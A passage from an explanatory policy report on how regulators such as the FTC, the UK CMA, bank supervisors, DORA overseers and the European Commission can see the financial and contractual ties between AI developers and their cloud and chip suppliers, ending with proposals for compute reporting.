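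Purchase commitments also tied developers to their investors. Public reports put Google's investment in Anthropic at $2.55 billion and Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $3 billion or more, so Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than it had received from it. At least one cloud company said publicly that it negotiated investments and cloud contracts separately. The FTC staff doubted this because internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

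Even without a commitment, leaving a cloud takes time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving in December 2020, 17 months later. OpenAI was much smaller then, so this is only a rough guide to how long a move would take today. Leaving is harder if it also means changing chips, because Nvidia's CUDA software works only with Nvidia's chips and Amazon's equivalent works only with Amazon's. In 2024, Amazon and Google offered their AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that had written its software for those chips would have had to change chips to leave.

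The documents revealed the most about how partners share and use confidential information. At least one cloud company received weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. According to another document, placing employees inside the partner company was the main way to transfer technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models, and one saw its partnership as a temporary measure until its own models could compete. In another internal document, a company described the risk of cloud partners "cloning" a developer's research.

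The FTC staff did not establish that any cloud company had used such information to harm its partner. The developers also got a lot in return, including engineering support, access to the cloud companies' business customers, and discounts, some much larger than those publicly advertised. The investment may even have made one cloud company less of a rival, since its executives agreed that spending twice on generative AI made little sense.

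The staff repeatedly wrote "at least one partnership" because they had to protect trade secrets. They combined findings or removed names, and blacked out amounts, contract terms and the sources of many quotations. Readers can learn that a developer had to share its finances with a competitor, but often not which developer. For instance, a bank that lends to Anthropic can't tell whether the strictest terms apply to Anthropic or to OpenAI.

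Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but objected to its fifth section, on how the partnerships might affect competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He advised readers to skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, suggested a future study of whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech in consumer products. Each joined the other's statement.

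Their criticism is fair but limited. The staff had gathered no evidence from competing developers or smaller cloud companies, and they acknowledged that measuring the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. However, both commissioners valued the report's description of the contracts, which is the relevant evidence on whether suppliers have the means to influence developers.

### The British merger decisions

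Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships, but it had to decide whether each counted as a merger. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, two businesses merge when they come under common ownership or control. The law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect another company's policy, for instance by vetoing a plan. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is legal control. Moving from one level to the next counts as a new merger.

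The target must also have enough turnover in Britain, or the two companies together must supply more than 25 per cent of some product or service there. The CMA has four months from a deal's completion, or from when the material facts become known if that is later, to refer the completed deal for an in-depth investigation.

For cloud contracts, the CMA asks whether a developer depends on its supplier so much that the supplier can influence the developer's commercial policy. It developed this test in a case about Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The CMA accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral, but the law firm Weil notes that the decision still sets out the framework.

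The CMA concluded that it could not review any of the three partnerships, for a different reason each time.

| Partnership | Decision | Finding on influence | Why the CMA could not review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | None reached | Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million, and the companies did not meet the 25 per cent test |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | The companies had not come under common control |
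| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | A high level of material influence | Microsoft's influence had not risen to de facto control |

**Amazon and Anthropic.** The CMA considered whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, but didn't need to decide because the partnership met neither size test, according to its statement in The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. Silicon Republic's *UK competition watchdog closes Amazon-Anthropic probe* reports the turnover and market-share figures. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) had argued that the companies couldn't plausibly reach a 25 per cent market share, because they overlapped only in developing foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), where the CMA had counted more than 300 competitors. But very few of those 300 can train a frontier model, so a narrower market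 definition might have led to a different result.

Amazon had obtained the right to consult with Anthropic and advise it on significant business issues. Anthropic also had to tell Amazon first about any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. That could put off other buyers, who might spend months preparing a bid only for Amazon to beat it. The CMA named the notification right in the summary of its decision, but the corresponding passage of the full text has a blank after the consultation rights.

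The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) explains why Google's similar consultation rights did not amount to material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and could not appoint a director. Other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's, had the same or similar consultation rights. Anthropic also bought compute from both Amazon and Google, seemingly to avoid depending on one supplier. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests.

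Google's consultation rights were in a side letter, a separate agreement that supplements the main contracts. The companies signed the first version in October 2022. Google's announcements of its investments did not disclose these rights, and the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic.

The third case, Microsoft and OpenAI, offers the best evidence of a supplier using its position. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had few formal governance rights but had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA also found that Microsoft's control of OpenAI's compute let it exert "significant pressure". The CMA removed most of the details from the published text, but the text still says that one Microsoft practice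 affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

In early 2023, for example, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its product using the standard interface that OpenAI sells to any developer. The published decision doesn't establish that Microsoft blocked the plan. Microsoft also seems to have been content to let OpenAI put ChatGPT into Apple's devices.

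The CMA had opened its investigation because OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Microsoft heard of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did, which does not suggest control. It then offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. The CMA found that Altman might not have returned without this support, but that most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign. It concluded that Microsoft influenced these events but was not the driving force.

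OpenAI changed its account during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using that position. The published decision omits the wording of that description. Both accounts may have been self-serving. The first would have helped the partnership avoid review. When OpenAI gave the second, it was planning a corporate restructuring that it said Microsoft had an incentive to use as leverage. The CMA therefore relied heavily on internal documents from both companies, including some written before the investigation began.

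The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft did not have de facto control of OpenAI, because OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests by finding new investors, pursuing deals with other companies and obtaining compute elsewhere. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity. For most new capacity it kept only a right of first refusal, meaning that OpenAI had to offer it the business first but could go elsewhere if Microsoft couldn't supply enough. Microsoft also let OpenAI build capacity with other companies for research and training, which made it possible to create Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Microsoft remained the only supplier of compute for the models that OpenAI sold to software developers.

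The change came late in the CMA's investigation and contributed a good deal to its conclusion. The companies may have made the change partly to satisfy regulators, but they also had a strong commercial reason, because OpenAI's demand for compute had grown quickly.

TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports critics' suspicion that government pressure on regulators to promote economic growth had also influenced the decision. The decision came one day after the inquiry formally launched, which critics had reason to find odd. But the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the authority had invited comments fifteen months earlier, so the one-day inquiry was a formality and is poor evidence that the decision was rushed. The timetable doesn't show whether political pressure affected the outcome.

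The case also exposed a gap in the law. A supplier that invests early can later increase its influence a great deal without triggering a review, as long as it doesn't come to determine the developer's policy. Microsoft has had material influence over OpenAI since its first investment of $1 billion in 2019, as Microsoft acknowledged. The CMA did not investigate then, because the AI industry was at an early stage and OpenAI was selling nothing in Britain. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the CMA again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft probably had material influence already. By 2025 it was too late to review the original deal. The CMA stressed that its decision in the case did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

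### Developers have bargaining power too

Since these investigations, OpenAI has added Amazon as a supplier, and Anthropic has added Microsoft. Exclusivity did not bind OpenAI permanently, but it took OpenAI more than five years to gain the right to use other clouds for most purposes.

A very large customer can also put pressure on its suppliers. The FTC staff quote a cloud company's internal complaint that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" at steep discounts. (GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) At the time, some developers were waiting months for AI servers, and one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups. The largest customers could therefore still negotiate during a shortage that hurt small customers most.

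Cloud companies valued these customers for more than their payments. At least one saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training its models solely on a competitor's chips. Another feared missing the chance to develop important technology if it waited for its own models to mature. A developer can use such fears in negotiations by offering its next model or its help with chip design to whichever supplier gives the best terms.

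Suppliers that own shares in a developer have a further reason not to put pressure on it, because they lose money if its value falls. If Microsoft had withheld chips in late 2025 and this had cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, Microsoft's stake of about $135 billion would have lost about $13.5 billion. Microsoft might still have accepted that loss to protect a more valuable business of its own, such as its office software.

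How much a developer can demand depends on how easily its supplier could replace it. FTC staff quote a document in which one cloud company reasoned that building for its partner carried little risk, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the partner couldn't pay. That was a reasonable view during a shortage. In a glut, the supplier would find it much harder to find another customer, and the developer could demand lower prices or a shorter contract. The owner of a huge site built for one tenant, such as OpenAI's campus in Ohio, would be in a particularly weak position.

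At the time of the CMA's decision in March 2025, Microsoft was also protected by a broad licence to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions that included artificial general intelligence. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." A supplier without such a licence would have had more reason to worry about OpenAI's threat to leave.

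### Several suppliers, or the same dependence spread out

Having several suppliers reduces each one's control most when the developer can move work between them. Suppose a developer needs $30 billion of compute a year and has promised to buy $10 billion from each of three suppliers. If one supplier objects to a new product, the developer can't take its $10 billion elsewhere without paying for both the old contract and the replacement. It is still better off than with a single supplier, because a dispute threatens only a third of its compute. But if it had promised only $6 billion to each, it could place the other $12 billion wherever the terms were best, and all three suppliers would have a reason to please it.

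On its own, the number of suppliers is therefore a poor measure of a developer's independence. The CMA similarly said in the Google case that non-exclusive supply didn't rule out material influence by one supplier, or even both. The published decision doesn't include either supplier's share of Anthropic's compute, so outsiders can't judge how evenly Anthropic divided its purchases.

Different clouds may also rely on the same chipmaker. A developer that writes its software for Nvidia's chips can move between clouds fairly easily, because most of them offer those chips, but it still depends on Nvidia. Chips designed by Amazon or Google are an alternative, but they can tie the developer to the cloud that provides them. Anthropic has used Google's chips and agreed to use Amazon's for future models, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia but requires its engineers to support several kinds of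 hardware.

Spreading consultation rights among several investors may weaken each one's influence, as the CMA argued in the Google case. Amazon and Google compete, so they will often give Anthropic conflicting advice. But some of their interests coincide. Both rent out compute, for instance, so if Anthropic planned to build its own data centres and buy less from cloud companies, two of its largest suppliers might raise the same objection.

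Having more suppliers can expose more of a developer's confidential information. Cloud companies sell access to other companies' models through their own platforms. The FTC staff pointed out that this lets the cloud companies see how customers use each model, whether or not they have invested in its developer. Microsoft alone reported nearly 1,700 models on its platform in May 2024. A developer that sells through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms reaches more customers, but it lets three companies that build competing models see part of its sales.

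## Which regulators can already demand this information?

The American and British competition authorities read the contracts between developers and cloud companies because they had opened a study or a merger inquiry. Other regulators collect information continuously, and together they can see much of the ties. But each can question only certain companies, usually for one purpose. Bank supervisors know about loans, for example, while the European Commission can find out how much compute a developer used to train a model. No authority regularly receives both financial and technical information about the ties.

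### Bank supervisors

A bank supervisor can ask a bank for almost anything about its business, without suspecting any wrongdoing. If the bank has lent money to a data centre, examiners can read the loan file, which should contain the lease, a valuation of the building and any guarantee. They can't ask the tenant or the guarantor the same questions.

Regulators already receive much of this information in routine filings. American banks file a quarterly Call Report, and their holding companies file a similar form, the FR Y-9C. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* draws on both. These forms group loans into broad types, such as business loans and commercial property, so they don't identify loans for AI data centres. The largest banks also submit data on each corporate loan of $1 million or more for the annual stress test, in which the Federal Reserve estimates whether they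 could survive a severe recession. Euro area banks report business loans one by one to a database called AnaCredit once a borrower's debt to the bank reaches €25,000, and they name any guarantor.

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve put the largest American bank holding companies' exposure to the AI sector at close to $1 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the total covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles, and utilities that take part in the financing. The total probably includes ordinary lending to companies such as Microsoft, and if so, it overstates how much the banks have lent for AI. The Federal Reserve described the banking system as sound and resilient.

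Bank supervisors also have a rule that could reveal when several borrowers depend on the same company. International standards generally limit a bank's exposure to one borrower to 25 per cent of the bank's core capital, and the bank must treat several borrowers as one if trouble at one would probably spread to the others. A bank that lent to five data centres with the same tenant might have to add the five loans together. But each bank adds up only its own loans. If five banks each lent to a different one of these data centres, all five could be well under the limit, and only a supervisor who compared their files would notice the common tenant.

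Supervisors have recently asked banks more about using AI than about lending to AI companies. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models. The regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) for cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank feared that AI could disrupt financial markets sooner than expected, so they were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Answers to the US regulators' questions would help a supervisor learn which banks rely on which models, but not which banks have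 lent money to the models' developers.

On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for examiners who review banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The framework also covers the banks' technology suppliers but creates no new requirements (National Law Review, *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, 2026).

On 13 November a leading US bank regulator warned banks that finance the AI buildout about opaque funding arrangements, hardware that loses value quickly and opposition to data-centre projects, Hill (2026) reports. An examiner could check each of these risks at a particular bank by asking who ultimately pays the rent, whether the borrower will repay the loan before the chips lose their value, and whether the site has its permits. A day earlier, the OCC had reported that credit risk was modest overall at the banks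 it supervises, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Flags Credit, Market, Compliance and Operational Risks* (2026). Both statements can be true, since risk may be modest on average but higher at a few banks with large AI loans.

Bank supervisors see much less when the lender is not a bank. Suppose a bank lends $500 million to a private credit fund, and the fund lends the money to ten data centres. The supervisor can see the loan to the fund and ask what the bank knows about the ten borrowers, but it usually can't question the fund itself. The fund's accounts also may not reveal that its borrowers are in trouble. The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective Spring 2026* (2026) warns that funds increasingly restructure loans or let borrowers add unpaid interest to their debt, which may hide a decline in credit quality.

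Some ties involve no lender. Amazon's investment in OpenAI and OpenAI's promise to buy Amazon's cloud services could both double without changing what any bank reports.

### Regulators of banks' technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives financial regulators some power over companies outside finance. Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies must keep a register of their contracts for technology services and report it to their regulators. The standard form has fields for the supplier and its parent company, the yearly cost, the business function that relies on the service, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. If a service supports a critical or important function, firms must also list its main subcontractors.

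For instance, a bank that used OpenAI's models for an important function might list OpenAI as its supplier and Microsoft, whose cloud runs the models, as a subcontractor. Similar entries from 200 banks would show regulators that all 200 depended on the same two companies, but not whether Microsoft owned shares in OpenAI or how much OpenAI had promised to spend on Microsoft's cloud.

DORA's registers are the closest existing equivalent to a register of ties between developers and their compute suppliers. But they only cover contracts that support a service to a financial firm, directly or through a chain of suppliers, so a developer's largest training centre might never appear in them.

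The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how many financial firms rely on a supplier, how important those firms are, what they use the service for and how easily they could replace it. In 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, according to Taralej's *Доставчици на изкуствен интелект може да попаднат под финансов надзор в ЕС*, a Bulgarian account of a Reuters report.

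One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer of each critical supplier. It can demand contracts and business documents, including information about any company the supplier has outsourced operations to, and it can inspect the supplier's premises. If the supplier refuses, the overseer can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A supplier with an annual turnover of $100 billion would risk about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million over six months. The overseer can only recommend changes to the supplier's practices, but as a last resort national regulators can make financial firms stop using the supplier.

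European supervisors expect to use these powers on AI developers. Marc Andries, who leads the joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters in December 2026 that AI suppliers would probably meet the criteria as finance adopts the technology, but he gave no date. Taralej reports that an official at the Central Bank of Ireland expected the first designation soon. Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, suggested that regulators might one day set deadlines for installing security updates, because AI speeds up the discovery of new weaknesses.

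According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), a November paper from the European Central Bank found that institutions using the same AI technology could face shared risks even when they used it for different tasks. The paper called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

If the authorities designated OpenAI, its overseer could probably obtain its main cloud contracts, because banks that use OpenAI would lose the service if OpenAI lost its compute. The contracts would help the overseer judge whether a supplier could cut OpenAI off and how quickly OpenAI could move elsewhere. The overseer would find it harder to justify questions about Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus, because the guarantee protects the owner of the buildings and its lenders. It could argue that OpenAI might lose the data centre if it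 missed a rent payment, which would interrupt the service, but this argument would be weaker if no European bank's work runs there.

Designation also depends on how much financial firms use a supplier, not on how much the supplier owes. A developer with enormous commitments but few banking customers would stay outside DORA's oversight, even if its failure would cause large losses for lenders.

Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties, but the Treasury chooses the companies after consulting the financial regulators. It can designate a supplier only if it concludes that a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then demand information and set rules that bind the supplier directly. Designated companies must report serious incidents, assess their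 own resilience each year, and map the people, technology and suppliers that their services to financial firms depend on.

Google Cloud has this status, which let the regulators question it about its London outage. Google's map should include the power supply and equipment behind its services to British banks, but would not need to include Google's shares in Anthropic or Anthropic's commitment to buy Google's cloud services.

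The United States has no public list of critical suppliers like DORA's. The Bank Service Company Act lets federal bank regulators examine the services that an outside company performs for a bank, broadly as if the bank performed them itself. The Act covers a cloud company's work for banks, but not its contracts with AI developers.

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of the heads of the American financial regulators, chaired by the Treasury secretary. The Council can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten financial stability. This takes a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary's. The Federal Reserve can then examine the company and its subsidiaries and demand reports from them.

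The Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Council, defines a nonbank financial company as one that gets at least 85 per cent of its revenue from financial activities or has at least 85 per cent of its assets in them. Nvidia sells chips, Microsoft sells software and cloud services, and OpenAI sells access to models, so none of them appears close to qualifying, however large their guarantees and commitments become. That includes Nvidia, even though its guarantees and shareholdings connect it to so much of the industry. A private credit fund that lends to data centres could qualify.

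The Council has rarely used the power. It designated four companies, all in 2013 and 2014, and by the end of 2018 none of them still had the status.

In 2023 the Council issued guidance that made designation easier by dropping a 2019 requirement to first weigh the costs and benefits and assess how likely the company was to get into serious difficulty. A 2026 proposal would partly reverse that change, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026). Which guidance applies could affect a large private credit fund, but it makes almost no difference to developers and chipmakers, because the 85 per cent rule is in the statute and the Council can't change it through guidance.

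The Council can also recommend that other regulators apply stricter standards to a financial activity, such as lending to data centres with financially weak tenants. The regulators may decline if they explain why.

Mehta proposes a separate category for AI, modelled on the stricter rules for the world's most important banks. A "systemically important AI institution" would be a developer whose failure or compromise would have serious consequences for the AI industry, partly because of the compute concentrated in it. The proposal would avoid the 85 per cent rule, but it would begin as a voluntary pilot, so regulators would gain no new power to demand information until Congress passed a law.

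The Office of Financial Research, a less well-known part of the Treasury that collects data for the Council, has a more useful power. After checking whether another regulator already has the data, it can require reports from financial companies and enforce its demands by subpoena. In 2024 it adopted a rule that makes some firms report daily on a part of the market for short-term loans backed by securities. Regulators had been unable to see that part of the market clearly.

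The Office could in principle do the same for private credit by requiring large funds to report each data-centre loan, with the building's tenant and any guarantor. A supervisor could then see whether the ten data centres in the earlier example had ten tenants or one. The 2024 rule took about 16 months from proposal to adoption, so the Office would have to start well before a crisis. It could not send the same order to OpenAI or Nvidia, which are not financial companies.

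### Securities and insurance regulators

Companies with shares listed in the United States must publish quarterly accounts and promptly report major new agreements. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask a company to explain or expand its disclosures, and the SEC can subpoena documents when it investigates a possible violation. Outsiders know the conditions of Nvidia's Ohio guarantee because of the company's SEC filing.

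The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion in obligations across seven companies, all of them publicly listed. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that these obligations include energy contracts and guarantees linked to the resale value of specialised chips. OpenAI is not among the seven, though several of them have large contracts with it. A private company can raise billions from professional investors without publishing accounts, so the SEC may learn of its commitments only from its listed partners. Those partners disclose what matters to their own investors, and a $1 billion contract that is vital to a neocloud may be too small for Microsoft to mention.

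Managers of private funds file a confidential report, Form PF, with the SEC, and the Council can also use it. The form covers a fund's size, borrowing and broad types of investment, but not every loan.

American insurers must give their state regulators a list of every bond they own. EconoTimes reports that life insurers hold some of the riskier debt and equity from data-centre financing. Insurance regulators could therefore trace part of the debt to particular projects. They would still have to find out who rents each data centre, because the bond's issuer is often a special-purpose vehicle with an unfamiliar name.

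Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, writes that the Federal Reserve's report concluded that the links among technology companies, lenders and financing vehicles "necessitate close monitoring". Each American regulator can monitor some of the lenders closely, but regulators mostly depend on what the developers and their suppliers choose or have to publish for information about those companies.

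### The EU AI Act

The financial regulators learn little about how developers use their compute, but the European Commission can ask about this under the EU AI Act. Developers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources and time used for training and the energy consumed. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes the model poses a systemic risk. Here the term means possible large-scale harm from a very capable model, rather than a chain of financial losses. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold and must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

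The Commission can demand the documentation and any other information it needs to check that a developer is complying with the Act. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent requests for information that month. A developer that refuses a formal request or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

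The Commission has to connect each question to a duty under the Act. It could probably ask OpenAI who operates the data centre that holds a model and who can enter it, since both affect security. It would struggle to justify asking how much rent OpenAI owes there, or who pays if OpenAI can't. A developer could also report its training compute accurately without identifying who supplied the chips or how long the contract lasts.

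These powers mostly don't cover suppliers. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia release their own models, so the Commission can question them as developers, but not about the capacity they sell to others. Mehta also points out that the Act largely doesn't cover tools a developer builds purely for internal use. A developer that devoted a growing share of its compute to such tools could become much more dependent on its suppliers without having to tell the Commission.

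Technical information is even harder for regulators to get in the United States. An earlier federal attempt to make developers report their compute did not last. Mehta notes that neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, can require developers to report AI incidents.

### Who could see the whole of one deal?

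Several regulators could obtain information about OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, which SB Energy owns. Nvidia disclosed its guarantee to the SEC, and the public can read the main terms. If SB Energy borrows from banks, their supervisors can examine the loans and should find the lease in the files. If it borrows from private credit funds, no regulator will automatically receive the same details. If it sells bonds to insurers, state regulators will find them in the insurers' lists of investments. If OpenAI trains a model at the campus for the European market, the European Commission could ask how much compute it used there. Regulators could use DORA's registers to identify the European banks that rely on that model.

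A regulator with all these records could find out which banks would lose money if OpenAI stopped paying its rent, and which of those banks would also lose a service they need. The records would currently be spread across at least four places, and some of the loans might not be recorded in any of them.

The Bank of England supervises banks and oversees critical third parties, so it comes closest to regularly seeing both what banks have lent and what technology they depend on. The European Central Bank is in a similar position because it supervises the largest euro area banks and its staff can join the teams that examine critical suppliers under DORA. Each can therefore compare the two kinds of information, but neither routinely receives developers' contracts with their compute suppliers.

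The European Commission enforces both the AI Act and EU competition law, but EU law generally prevents it from using documents from a competition investigation for other purposes, such as enforcing the AI Act.

In the United States, the FTC has collected commercial terms and technical information together only once, when it studied the cloud partnerships in 2024. It sent no orders to chipmakers, landlords or lenders. It could send new orders to chipmakers such as Nvidia and landlords such as SB Energy under the same law. Banks are exempt from that law, but their supervisors can already question them. If the FTC and the bank supervisors were willing to work together and share what they found, they could collect most of what a register of ties would contain. They would have to repeat the exercise to keep the information current.

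The table compares the main powers.

| Authority | Whom it may question | What it may ask | What triggers the power | Ties it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisors | Banks and their holding companies | Loans, collateral, guarantees, use of AI | None needed: supervision is continuous | Lending by funds, unless a bank finances it; supplier investments and cloud contracts |
| EU overseers under DORA | Financial firms; suppliers designated as critical | Technology contracts, subcontractors, resilience | Registers: automatic. Suppliers: designation, based on financial firms' reliance | Shareholdings, guarantees, and compute that doesn't support financial firms |
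| UK financial regulators | Critical third parties, such as Google Cloud | Incidents, resilience, the supply chain behind services to financial firms | Designation by the Treasury | The same ties as under DORA |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Nonbank financial companies | Through the Federal Reserve: finances, activities and risks | Two-thirds vote, including the Treasury secretary's | Developers, chipmakers and cloud companies, under the 85 per cent rule |
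| Office of Financial Research | Financial companies, probably including large private credit funds | Data needed to assess threats to financial stability | A decision to collect data, after checking what other regulators hold | Contracts and investments between non-financial companies |
| SEC | Listed companies; managers of private funds | Accounts, major agreements, fund borrowing | Regular filings; subpoenas require an investigation | Private developers' accounts; contracts too small to matter to a listed partner |
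| US insurance regulators | Insurers | Every bond held | Regular filings | The tenant or guarantor behind a bond, unless they ask |
| European Commission under the AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Training compute, safety, security of infrastructure | A need to check compliance with the Act | Debts, guarantees, investments and most purchase commitments |
| Competition authorities | Companies in a study or inquiry; the FTC can't question banks | Contracts, internal documents, influence over decisions | The FTC can open a study at will; the UK authority's merger powers require a possible merger | Changes after the inquiry ends |

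## What happened when governments tried to collect data on compute?

Legislators wrote most of the powers described so far for banks, stock markets or mergers, but governments have also tried to collect data on chips and compute directly. The United States surveyed AI developers in January 2024 and proposed two permanent reporting rules that year, but neither had taken effect when President Trump revoked the executive order on which they were largely based. An earlier US request for information about the 2021 chip shortage produced useful results in four months, even though responding was voluntary.

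### Know-your-customer checks for compute

Banks must verify their customers' identities and keep a record of the checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of compute, to close a gap in American export controls. The controls had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from an American cloud company, which had no duty to check its customers' identities.

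Egan and Heim advised against banning such rentals. A cloud company can cut a customer off at any time, whereas a seller has no control over a chip once it is sold abroad. They also hoped the checks would show the US government which domestic companies were working on the most capable models.

The checks would apply only to customers that used more than a set amount of compute. Cloud companies would keep records on these customers and report any that matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. Egan and Heim wanted to define the threshold as a total number of calculations, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can easily convert chip-hours into calculations.

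Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours, and each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The customer can do at most 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations on those machines, about a third of 10²⁶, the threshold the US government later chose. The invoice alone is therefore enough to rule out a training run above that threshold on those machines.

### What a cloud company can see of its customer's work

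In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud companies keep records for regulators. A regulator could ask for a customer's overall use of compute, while more detailed records would stay confidential unless an enforcement case or a court required them. To find out what records already exist, the researchers interviewed six cloud companies and read the privacy policies of several more.

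| Information | Does the cloud company have it? | What it can show | How a customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Who is renting | By falsifying much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer can have used | Almost impossible |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work resembles training | By changing how the work runs, probably at a cost in speed |
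| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some companies do | The same, in more detail | The same |
| Code, training data, model settings | No, by design | What the customer is actually building | No need to hide it |

Training a frontier model leaves a recognisable pattern, with tens of thousands of chips working at a steady rate, exchanging data in regular ways and having little contact with the internet. In tests, software that looked for such patterns told different kinds of AI work apart with 95 per cent accuracy. But the researchers had mostly generated the test data themselves, on a few types of machine, and real use varies much more. Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high. If it applied equally to harmless work, a cloud company that checked 200 harmless jobs would wrongly flag about ten.

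A customer can also divide its work among suppliers. If the customer in the earlier example rented the same capacity from each of three cloud companies, it could do 1.08 × 10²⁶ calculations in total, and each company would see only a third of them. Training one model across three clouds would be difficult, but frontier developers already split their other work among suppliers for commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues therefore recommended standard reports that regulators could combine.

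Many of the largest suppliers also have an interest in what they would report. If Microsoft reported OpenAI for breaking a rule, for instance, it could reduce the value of its own stake in the company. Heim and colleagues noted the competition inquiries into such partnerships, but expected their scheme to have only a limited effect on competition because it would cover so few companies. They also argued that a developer with its own data centres should not be able to avoid the rules by treating its compute as internal. Without that condition, the scheme would not cover most of what Google does.

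### Quarterly reports on training runs and clusters

The US government took up parts of these proposals in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of the most capable models, from owners of large computing clusters, and from cloud companies whose foreign customers trained large models.

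To get information from the developers and cluster owners, the department relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to provide information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. On 26 January 2024 the department sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models, or planning to. Major developers and compute suppliers had answered by September, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The department does not appear to have published even a summary of their answers.

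That month the department's export-control bureau proposed to make the reports quarterly. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), would have covered two activities:

- training any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations
- acquiring or building a cluster that could do more than 10²⁰ calculations a second for AI training, with connections between its machines faster than 300 gigabits a second

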